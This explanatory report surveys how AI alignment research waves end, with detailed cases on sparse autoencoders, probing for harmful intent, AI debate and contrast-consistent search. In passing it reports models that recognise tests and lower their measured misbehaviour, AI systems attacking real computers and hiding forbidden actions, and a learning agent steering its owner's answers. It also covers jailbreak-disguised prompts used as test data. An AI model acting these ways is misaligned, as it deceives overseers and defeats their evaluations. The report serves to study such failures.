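# How alignment research waves end: published negative results or silence

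## What counts as the end of a research wave, and what can it leave on record?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, and how to detect when they do not. Its researchers work in safety teams at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, in non-profit organisations, universities and government institutes, or alone on grants. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, sorts one year of public work into about 70 lines of research. It puts safety staff at under 5% of the workforce at each of the five large AI companies it compares. Gavin, who signed the survey's 2023 edition with only a first name, wrote that the active lines of research had changed completely in five years.

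Alignment research appears in venues that differ in who checks it. Machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML send papers to reviewers. The preprint server arXiv posts papers without peer review, often months before a conference version. LessWrong is a discussion site open to anyone, and the Alignment Forum is its smaller companion for alignment researchers; on both, readers criticize posts in public comments after publication. Companies also run research blogs, some of them deliberately informal. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved tool for reading a model's internal activity, and their team at Anthropic asked readers to treat the note like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The team also uses the series for minor points that will probably never become a paper. According to Arb Research, OpenAI now puts much of its public safety work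 into system cards, the long documents that accompany new models.

### Waves and agendas

A research wave is a rise and later fall, over a few years, in the number of people working on one topic. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, measured similar curves on a larger scale. They took about 1.45 million arXiv papers dated up to 2018 and computed each field's share of all papers in each year. Raw counts would have misled them, because the total was doubling every six years and almost any field would have seemed to grow. For the 72 fields with suitable data they fitted a Gumbel distribution:

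G(t) = (1/β) · exp(−(t − α)/β) · exp(−exp(−(t − α)/β))

Here t is the time since the field's first paper, α is the time of the peak, and β sets how stretched the curve is. The fit was good for 66 of the 72. The curve rises steeply and falls slowly, with only 1/e of the area under it, about 37%, before the peak. A field that follows it still has more than half of its activity to come when the decline begins, and the curve never reaches zero.

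Alignment topics are smaller and younger than arXiv fields such as combinatorics, so the same curve may not fit them. A topic's share of the field can also mislead when the field is growing. Arb Research estimates that AI safety grows by around 20% a year. At that rate, a topic that kept the same number of people would fall to 58% of its former share in three years. This report therefore defines a wave by the number of people working on it.

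An agenda is a named line of research with a stated plan for how it would make AI safer. Arb Research uses the word more loosely, for any cluster of work that shares methods, aims or a circle of collaborators. Agendas vary widely in size. Gavin's 2023 edition estimated that 80 people worked full-time on fully reverse-engineering neural networks, and that one person studied whether a particular Google system had learned to do reinforcement learning. A one-person agenda can end without ever having been part of a wave, and a few people can keep working on an agenda after a large wave subsides.

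### Five endings

Some waves end in a published negative result, which is a finding that the method does not do what its proponents hoped or does it no better than a simpler method. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published one in 2025 about sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features.

A post-mortem is a written account of why a project failed or stopped, by the people who did the work. In *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, the organiser of a programme lasting up to five weeks reports that it attracted 298 applicants and then "went wrong a lot", mostly through fixable mistakes.

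In an announced change of course, a team says publicly that it is leaving a topic, and may or may not give the evidence behind the decision. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from seeking a full account of how neural networks work to research likely to help safety immediately or within 18 months.

In silent fading, work stops and nobody says publicly what they found or why they stopped. Research on impact measures may be an example. These measures would penalise an AI system for changing its surroundings more than its task requires.

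Absorption means that an idea survives inside other work, often under a different name. The quantiliser is a proposed design that limits optimisation by staying close to a trusted range of behaviour. Developers do something similar in reinforcement learning when they use a penalty to keep a model close to an earlier version.

These endings can overlap. The Google DeepMind team used the title of one post to announce both its negative results and its decision to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. A departure also doesn't always imply a failure. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso expects current strategies to be enough, and that he quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

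### Negative results in machine learning

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) define a negative result statistically in *Position*, a conference paper that urges machine learning researchers to publish more of them. Researchers typically set out to reject the null hypothesis that their proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. Under their definition, a result is negative when the experiment does not give sufficient grounds for rejecting that hypothesis.

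The definition covers both a new method that is plainly worse than the baseline (the simple existing method researchers compare it against) and a test that is too small to show whether the new method is better. If scores vary widely between training runs, a handful of runs can miss a real gain. The experiment then yields a null result, meaning that researchers detected no difference, which does not prove that none exists.

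Karl and colleagues address the related objection that a method may fail only because someone tuned it badly or made a coding error. They reply that positive results face the same doubts, since a gain may come from a lucky setting or hand-picked data. That is fair, but a mistake behind a positive result is more likely to be found, because people who want to use the method will run it and may discover the problem. A mistaken negative result discourages people from trying the method, which makes the mistake harder to discover.

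Karl and colleagues also distinguish failures of new methods from failures of existing ones. A new method fails when it does not beat the state of the art. An existing method fails when it performs worse than researchers expected, either in a replication or under newly discovered conditions. They judge that failures of existing methods are better regarded and published more often. Their leading example is a 1994 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues on recurrent neural networks, which process sequences step by step. It showed that the training signal shrinks as it travels back through many steps, so the network struggles to learn from distant events. This negative result opened a line of research, and three years later Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced an architecture designed to avoid the problem.

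*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, contains failures of both sorts. Shone and Dunlap used single neurons, the basic units of a network, to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples, so whether the result is negative depends on the baseline. They also tested existing "unlearning" methods, which should remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and found that most appeared to hide it instead.

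Predictive performance is too narrow a measure for much of alignment, where a method may aim to explain or restrain a model. Some of the field's negative results are arguments, made without experiments, that a plan cannot work as stated. Stuart Armstrong, a research associate of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes one in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). With Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of DeepMind, Armstrong studied agents that learn what to value while acting, and showed that such an agent can manipulate its own "learning".

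In a toy example with invented numbers, a household robot must learn from its owner whether to cook or clean. It expects 10 points of reward if the answer is cooking and 2 if the answer is cleaning. If it asks a neutral question, the owner is equally likely to give either answer, so the robot expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points. If it asks a leading question that always produces the answer "cooking", it expects 10. A robot that maximises expected reward will therefore ask the leading question, whatever the owner actually prefers.

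Anyone can check an argument of this kind with pencil and paper, so it lasts unusually well as a record. But it refutes only the plan as stated. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the conditions under which an agent cannot influence what it learns, and some ways to make a manipulable learning process safe.

### Statement, reason and evidence

The end of a research wave can leave a statement that work stopped, a reason for stopping, and evidence others can check. These are easy to confuse because a frank announcement reads like a finding. The same MIRI update shows how much they can differ.

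In 2017 MIRI began looking for new foundations for AI that would not rely on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment developers use to train neural networks. The project became the largest focus of MIRI, which expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. In December 2020 Nate Soares, its executive director, stated plainly that the project had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there.

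Soares gives only a partial reason. He mentions slow progress relative to the expected arrival of AI with general human-level ability, but was unsure whether the fault lay in the team's execution, the difficulty of the domain or the underlying theory. The difference matters greatly to a newcomer, because poor execution would leave room for another team to try, whereas a flaw in the theory would be a warning to everyone. The update offers no evidence to settle the question, because MIRI had kept the research private. Outsiders could learn that two well-informed people had lost hope, but not what the team had built or where it failed. MIRI's next published strategy update, in 2024, quoted the same verdict on the project.

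Evidence can also appear without a statement that the work has stopped. Shone and Dunlap tested publicly available models, so others can rerun their work on unlearning, but their finding does not show whether the inventors of those methods have stopped working on them. Lindsey's announcement does include such a statement and gives several reasons, among them a growing need to investigate misbehaviour and a worry that more of models' reasoning goes unwritten. These are mainly reasons to change direction, and they do not settle whether the old aim was unachievable.

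| Ending | Statement that work stopped | Reason | Evidence others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published negative result | Sometimes | Often implied | Yes, if the methods are public |
| Post-mortem | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Announced change of course | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |
| Silent fading | No | No | No |
| Absorption | Rarely | Rarely | Only about the successor |

### Why an ending is hard to date

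Singh and colleagues included a field only if it peaked at least three years from either end of their data. With less hindsight, a temporary dip is hard to tell from a lasting decline. The same rule, applied at the end of 2026, would exclude every alignment topic that peaked after 2023.

Even within one organisation, people do not all stop at the same time. When MIRI scaled back its 2017 programme, some staff left, some moved to other experiments and some stayed to try to rescue it. Announcements also tend to come after the decisions they report. Lindsey's update of December 2026 describes priorities that had shifted "over the past year". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) used the same phrase a year earlier for the Google DeepMind team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The date on either post is therefore the latest possible date for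 the change.

Sometimes no post announces the end of a research wave. In the comments on *What just happened*, a LessWrong retrospective on the field, participants disagree about when MIRI gave up an early plan to build a self-improving AI with a small team. One commenter traces the plan to around 2013 and can recall or find "no clear retraction" until much later. The commenter adds that by 2016 MIRI had largely moved, or was already moving, to a different kind of target.

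Agendas also change names, and Gavin complained in 2023 that the field had no common knowledge of which ones people had abandoned and which they had merely renamed. The survey's categories change from year to year, so a heading that disappears may have merged with another. Private work can also make an active agenda look dead. Arb Research uses only public information, and its 2025 edition lists three groups that were active but had published no technical safety work that it knew of that year. It lists them separately from a "Graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive. According to the survey's *Methodology* page, the team checked most of these doubtful cases with people from the agendas.

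A research wave can also resume after it seems to have ended. Early interpretability researchers studied individual neurons, then largely turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders, partly because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that much of the field, Cammarata included, misread that evidence. Later changes in network design, with no change in model size or training data, made 99 to 100% of the neurons in an image model's last layer easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap have also returned to studying neurons. Singh and colleagues excluded fields with more than one peak from their analysis because a single rise and fall cannot describe them.

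## How did the wave of work on sparse autoencoders end?

Sparse autoencoders became popular when single neurons seemed uninterpretable. In 2023 Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small language model for *Towards Monosemanticity*. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Cammarata, who recalls that score in the Goodfire essay, had started a project at OpenAI that found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The leading explanation was superposition. On this view, a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons, so a researcher has to separate the concepts before interpreting them.

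### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model handles text in short pieces called tokens, and at each layer it represents a token as a list of several thousand numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts x into a much longer list, f, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Each entry of f is one feature, and σ sets weak entries to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and b to make the following loss as small as possible:

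loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original list and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty. S(f) grows with the number of active features (some versions add up their sizes instead of counting them), and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy. Without a penalty, the SAE could copy x through its many features, which would teach researchers nothing. The penalty makes the SAE describe each token using only a few features, and researchers hope that each will match a concept a person can name.

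Researchers train the SAE without specifying any concepts in advance. They then read the passages that activate a feature, often with a language model's help, and write a label for it. To train a linear probe, a researcher instead chooses a property first, such as harmful intent, collects examples with and without it, and fits a weighted sum of the numbers in x that separates the two groups. The probe detects only the property the researcher chose, but training it takes very little compute.

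### Hopes and early doubts

Two groups reported promising SAEs in 2023, and a large literature followed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists papers that lowered reconstruction error, made training more efficient or fixed particular weaknesses, along with large public collections of trained SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team released one such collection, Gemma Scope. The team later wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had thought SAEs might give it an interpretable representation of any activation, which would have made much of its other work far easier.

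The 2024 edition of the *Shallow review* estimated that 10 to 50 people worked full-time on sparse autoencoders. Mechanistic interpretability as a whole, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed DeepMind's Neel Nanda.

Some researchers had doubts early on. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of notes on LessWrong, Bushnaq (2024) pointed out that replacing a model's activity at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes the model much worse at predicting the next token. It becomes as bad as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought many outsiders had missed this because papers reported the damage on a linear scale. On that scale, a rise in prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same size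 as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, but it is much worse because the last reductions in error take the most computing power.

Leo Gao, who had worked on SAEs, basically agreed. Nanda agreed too, though he found the conversion into computing power hard to do well, and added that researchers did not know how to evaluate SAEs. No one has a list of the true concepts inside a language model to check an SAE's features against, so researchers had been improving the two terms of the loss instead. The DeepMind team admitted in its December 2025 post that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about whether SAEs offered what it wanted. The team could reduce the reconstruction error without knowing how useful the reduction was.

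### Google DeepMind's test

In spring 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and their colleagues on the DeepMind team published a different kind of test. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, SAEs should already make some practical task easier. The task they chose was detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests with jailbreaks, which are worded to trick a model into complying.

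They expected SAEs to have an advantage when the prompts changed. Any probe can fit accidental patterns in its training data, and a dense linear probe has many opportunities to do so because it can use every number in x. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have fewer opportunities and so generalise better.

The team worked on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The team took harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets, and disguised some of the harmful requests with four jailbreaks. It also made innocent prompts that looked harmful, for instance by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. This produced 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. The 3,850 test examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent instructions absent from the training data.

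Smith and colleagues scored each probe by the probability that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (the AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing). The dense linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the shifted test set. A probe that used a single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit even the training set. With about 20 features, an SAE probe fit the training set and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the shifted test set, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

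After the disappointing scores, the team checked whether it had given SAEs a fair chance. It had trained its original SAEs for the chat model on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's replies. It then tried training new SAEs entirely on chat data and fine-tuning the old ones on such data. Both helped by about the same amount, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. These tests partly answer the usual objection to a negative result, that the method failed only because the researchers tuned it badly.

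The team also trained a dense linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of on x. This lowered performance by less than 0.003 on familiar data, but on the shifted data it lowered performance by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with fine-tuned ones. The probe could use the whole reconstruction, so a shortage of features in the probe cannot explain the drop. The SAE must have discarded information that mattered when the prompts changed.

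Smith and colleagues could not say why their SAEs lost. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. Their SAEs might also have learned the relevant concepts messily or missed some of them, which better training could fix. Or the SAEs might represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones, so making a probe sparse would not favor the real ones. The researchers guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. Their result therefore does not show that all SAEs must lose.

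The test had other limits. The dense probe scored almost perfectly, so the best an SAE could realistically do was tie. The SAEs had also helped the team clean the data, which presumably made the linear probes generalise better. While inspecting SAE features, the team noticed one that seemed to respond to question marks and realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. Before the final comparison, it removed this and other accidental differences that the probes could otherwise have learned. Outsiders cannot repeat the shifted test exactly, because some of its data came from an internal chat dataset.

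The team published its findings as a less formal collection of "snippets" because it considered them a poor fit for a paper but thought others might benefit from them. The post also contains engineering advice, including a fix to the sparsity penalty. When the penalty counts active features, its average over many tokens is λ(p₁ + p₂ + …), where pᵢ is the share of tokens on which feature i fires. Only the sum affects the penalty, so in an invented example, two features that each fire on 10% of tokens incur the same penalty as a pair that fire on 19% and 1%. Training therefore does little to prevent features that fire very often, many of which nobody can interpret.

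Smith and colleagues changed the penalty on each feature to λpᵢ(1 + pᵢ/p₀), which rises steeply above a chosen frequency p₀. If p₀ is 10%, the penalty is now 0.40λ for the even pair and 0.56λ for the lopsided pair. This change largely eliminated the very frequent features and made reconstruction only slightly worse. It improved sparse autoencoders but didn't address whether they were worth using.

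The authors decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. They wrote that the harmful-intent result alone would not have been enough to make them change direction. They also relied on negative results from other groups: Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, Farrell and colleagues on unlearning, and Wu and colleagues, who built the AxBench benchmark, on steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity). They did not call SAEs useless or ask others to stop, and they said they might return to the research if someone made progress on the core problems.

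### The same question on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues, most of them at MIT, ran a much broader test. They assembled 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Their main results are for Gemma 2 9B, and they repeated the core ones on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

For each task they picked the SAE features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a simple classifier on them. They compared this with five baselines that use x directly: logistic regression (a standard linear probe), logistic regression after compressing the data, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

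With so many methods and settings, one of them will do well on the test data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose methods as a practitioner must, before seeing the test data. For each task, they picked the method that scored best on validation data and then recorded its test score. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. An extra option can lower the score if it sometimes does best on the validation data by chance.

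The researchers had not expected SAEs to help much when data was good. They therefore tried four harder conditions:

| Condition | What they varied | How they compared methods | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Simulated practitioner | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Simulated practitioner | No average gain |
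| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels randomly flipped | Directly against logistic regression | No average gain |
| Shifted test data | 8 datasets, with changes such as a different language | Directly against logistic regression | Often worse |

The direct comparisons were necessary because the practitioner's method depends on trustworthy validation data, which isn't available when labels are wrong or the test data differs from the training data. The SAE probes won on some individual datasets, but nobody could tell in advance which ones, so the wins did not lead to useful advice.

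In one follow-up, a language model ranked eight features by how relevant their labels were to the task. For a probe that looks for the phrase "living room", the top feature responded to mentions of living rooms, and the bottom one to objects used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the top feature improved the shifted-test score for this task and one other, by 0.024 and 0.052. A third task seemed to need all eight features. Spurious features therefore explain only some of the poor generalisation.

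Several apparent advantages of SAEs disappeared once researchers built better baselines. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found SAE probes slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse when they took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. According to Smith and colleagues' summary of the later result, taking the highest value can beat a dense probe that reads only one token, but it does not consistently beat a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. SAEs had also looked like a good way to find accidental patterns in a dataset, as in DeepMind's discovery about question marks. Kantamneni and colleagues found such patterns with an ordinary linear probe by looking at the passages it responded to most strongly.

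They also remarked that "surprisingly few negative results" existed on SAEs in practical tasks. They knew of two. One found SAE features worse than plain neurons at separating geographic information, and the other found SAEs worse than baselines at removing knowledge about bioweapons from a model. They could name only a few positive results as well, each about a single example. Most SAE papers had measured reconstruction error or something similar, so a shortage of practical tests probably explains more of the scarcity of negative results than any failures that researchers left unpublished.

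The agreement between this paper and the DeepMind post is weaker evidence than it looks, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both, and both studies relied mainly on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and on SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection. Repeating the work on Llama with another group's SAEs makes it less likely that one bad batch of SAEs explains the results. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, also found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did. Kantamneni and colleagues made their code public, so sceptics can rerun the experiments.

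### Failure or new priorities?

DeepMind made its decision in spring 2025 mostly because of failures. When the team announced its wider change of course in December, its post listed two separate sets of reasons.

The team was disappointed that ambitious reverse-engineering had achieved so little. SAEs and related methods still left significant errors in their reconstructions, with no sign that these would go away. AI had also changed. Newer models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising when they were being tested, and researchers had become better at training models with known hidden goals to practise on. The team added that its main argument was now simply that the new approach seemed likely to do more good.

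When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misbehaviour dropped unexpectedly to 0%, because the model had become much better at spotting tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic calculated a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They found the best direction using only one pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better on this new problem, despite years of work on them.

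Nanda was unusually open about the change. He described it in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the day after the post, and Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

Anthropic's December 2026 announcement gives more weight to new needs. Lindsey describes the old programme as an effort to break models into interpretable components and work out how these interact, which Anthropic had wanted SAEs to do. Lindsey attributes the shift largely to recent events. Claude Mythos 5.2 is far better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why.

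Anthropic's reasons for changing its priorities would hold even if SAEs worked well, so anyone deciding whether to start an SAE project in 2027 will learn more from DeepMind's failed probes. Anthropic's announcement is more recent, however, and covers a broader change.

### Did the wave end?

Work on SAEs has continued, although a team central to the wave has withdrawn from fundamental SAE research. The 2025 edition of the *Shallow review* still lists sparse coding, the family of methods to which SAEs belong, among its active agendas. In June 2026 Der, Kamath and Thompson, working through Anthropic's fellowship programme, introduced "turn-averaged" SAEs in one of the company's informal updates and described SAEs as a valuable tool. No one has published a count of SAE researchers for 2026, so it is unclear whether, or how far, their number has fallen.

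People who still see a use for SAEs can argue that probing was the wrong test. Someone has to decide what a probe should look for and collect labelled examples, whereas an SAE may reveal something nobody had thought of. The DeepMind team largely accepts this. In the December post, it credits SAEs with helping researchers discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and with extracting a hidden goal from a model. It recommends using SAEs for exploration and building a dataset once there is something definite to study. It also notes that another group found SAEs did better on one classification task, spotting personal information, though SAEs did worse on the English-only data.

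Some of the faults may also be fixable. SAEs suffer from feature absorption, in which a feature for a general concept fails to fire on cases that a more specific feature already covers. Smith and colleagues praised the Matryoshka SAE, which makes a fairly small change to the training loss, for substantially reducing absorption. They thought it extremely hard to tell fixable problems from fundamental ones, so they still considered further work on SAEs valuable.

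*the pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more basic objection that beating baselines is the wrong goal, because a method can do so without helping anyone understand the model better. That is a reasonable worry about a field that originally aimed at understanding. But the SAE researchers who measured reconstruction error were not measuring understanding either, and their standard was easier to meet without learning anything useful. The DeepMind team replies that understanding can also be tested, for example by checking whether researchers can find a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model.

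Part of the SAE idea survives in a newer method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Like an SAE, it compresses a model's activity into a form people can read and then rebuilds it, but it uses ordinary sentences instead of a list of features. One language model describes the activity, a second tries to reconstruct it from the description, and the researchers train both to reduce the reconstruction error. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents equipped with the method also did better than the baselines on an auditing benchmark.

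Kantamneni, who had led the 113-dataset study, was one of the new method's lead authors. The method still depends on reconstruction error, and its training does not directly reward true descriptions. According to the forum essay, the descriptions can wrongly attribute thoughts to the model being described. Because of this risk, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check their case studies with independent methods. They also report that the descriptions become more informative as training proceeds.

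Other researchers have stopped training a second network. Shone and Dunlap found that steering a model with plain neurons works about as well as using trained methods, and that plain neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey worked on the Jacobian lens, which uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation.

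Cammarata goes further and questions the premise of the whole SAE programme, that networks fold unrelated concepts together. If they never did, researchers spent years building a tool for a problem that did not exist. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron directions examined have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as "one job" and on how much weight to give weak activity, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

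Cammarata's diagnosis differs from DeepMind's. Smith and colleagues suspected that SAEs might be missing concepts or learning them badly, which would leave room for a better SAE. If Cammarata is right, researchers wouldn't need a better SAE, because they could read the original neurons. Chaudhary and Geiger's 2024 geographic test, in which neurons beat SAE features, fits that view, but it is only one test. Repeating the 113-dataset comparison with small sets of neurons in place of SAE features would be a more direct check.

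## Which other alignment projects published their failures, and where?

DeepMind's interpretability team reported its failed SAE probes in an informal post, while Kantamneni and colleagues reported theirs in a paper. Researchers on other alignment projects have used both formats, as well as forum dialogues and blogs, and the format has affected how much later readers can learn. The oldest case here is a 2020 forum post, and theorists were still revising their answer to it in July 2026.

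### Debate and the hidden flaw

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems through debate. Two AIs argue about a question too hard for a human to judge directly, and keep narrowing the dispute until it depends on one small claim the human can check. If the debaters had unlimited computing power, a judge who can check only short arguments could in theory settle enormously long ones.

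*Debate update*, a 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano, describes what happened when people played the debaters and the judge. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and exploited ambiguous words, so the researchers changed the rules to stop them. To counter ambiguity, for example, they let each debater question a copy of the opponent that did not know which part of the argument was in dispute. But they found no rule that stopped a dishonest debater from building a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

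Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number with no publicly known factorization. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so it must have smaller prime factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, because none are below some number X and none are above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but cannot say which. Anyone who could always tell would be able to factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range.

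Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong, and each round of debate halves the part in dispute. After ten rounds, one step remains for the judge to check. If the honest debater has to guess which half contains the error in every round, the debate ends at the wrong step once in 1,024 times. Otherwise, the judge sees a correct step and sides with the dishonest debater. A sound argument of the same length looks almost identical to the judge, because a dishonest opponent can also insist that it contains an error somewhere. To tell the two arguments apart, the judge would have to check roughly as many steps as the argument contains, which would make the debate unnecessary.

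Barnes and Christiano did not think the RSA example would defeat debate in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that type. Physics questions gave them more trouble, because for every one they studied, they could apparently construct a dishonest argument that they could not distinguish from an honest one. The dishonest debater repeatedly picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support the answer. The post links to several such arguments, which are evidence that the tactic exists, but it does not measure how often the tactic succeeds.

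The post also contained a hint of a solution. A judge could still trust a robust argument, meaning one that would fail only if it contained many flaws. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed a debate for such arguments in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The prover, Alice, breaks the answer into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, states how likely each is to be true, but doesn't have to find a false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question for the human. If Alice bet in the right direction, she earns more the further off Bob's probability was.

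If Alice hides one false subclaim among ten and neither debater knows which it is, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If Alice does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to at most 0.01. A flaw that Alice can't locate either therefore gives her almost no advantage.

But Bob can also defeat a correct argument by casting a little doubt on many of its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee an honest Alice a win only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a chain of q steps that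 must all hold, one error breaks the argument and ρ equals q, the worst possible value. Many of the honest physics arguments of 2020 were long chains. Under the new rules, an honest debater who can't find a more stable argument may lose, and the judge then rejects a true answer. A dishonest Alice gains no similar advantage from unstable arguments, because an honest Bob can win on average against those too.

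Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. The bound on Bob's size grows with

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

where q is the number of subclaims per round, n is the length of the question, d is the number of rounds and η is the margin of error. The factor 2^(3q) is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. Debaters can therefore split a claim into only a few parts at a time, which sits awkwardly with the need for plenty of overlapping evidence.

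The result is a proof about idealised debaters. An earlier preprint of it used the wrong kind of probability to define stability, which invalidated the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now co-authors.

### Contrast-consistent search

Debate relies on the arguments an AI makes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which tries to find what a model represents as true from its internal activity rather than its statements. CCS used no labels because it was meant to work even on questions people cannot answer.

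They turned each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activity on both. From each recording they subtracted the average for its group, "Yes" or "No", so that the probe would not simply learn which word came last. The probe then gave each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. They trained it to minimise this loss, averaged over all questions:

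loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could do this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term adds a penalty unless one probability is close to zero. A probe that outputs 1 for every true statement and 0 for every false one has a loss of zero.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When prompts began with wrong answers, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80%. Burns and colleagues argued that the method worked because few features other than truth were likely to satisfy the loss.

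A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions minimizes the loss equally well. If h is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, according to any rule, then a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss. The first term is [h − h]² = 0, and the second is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 because either h or 1 − h is always zero. For example, if h is 1 when a question has an even number of letters, the probe has a perfect loss but detects only whether the number of letters is even.

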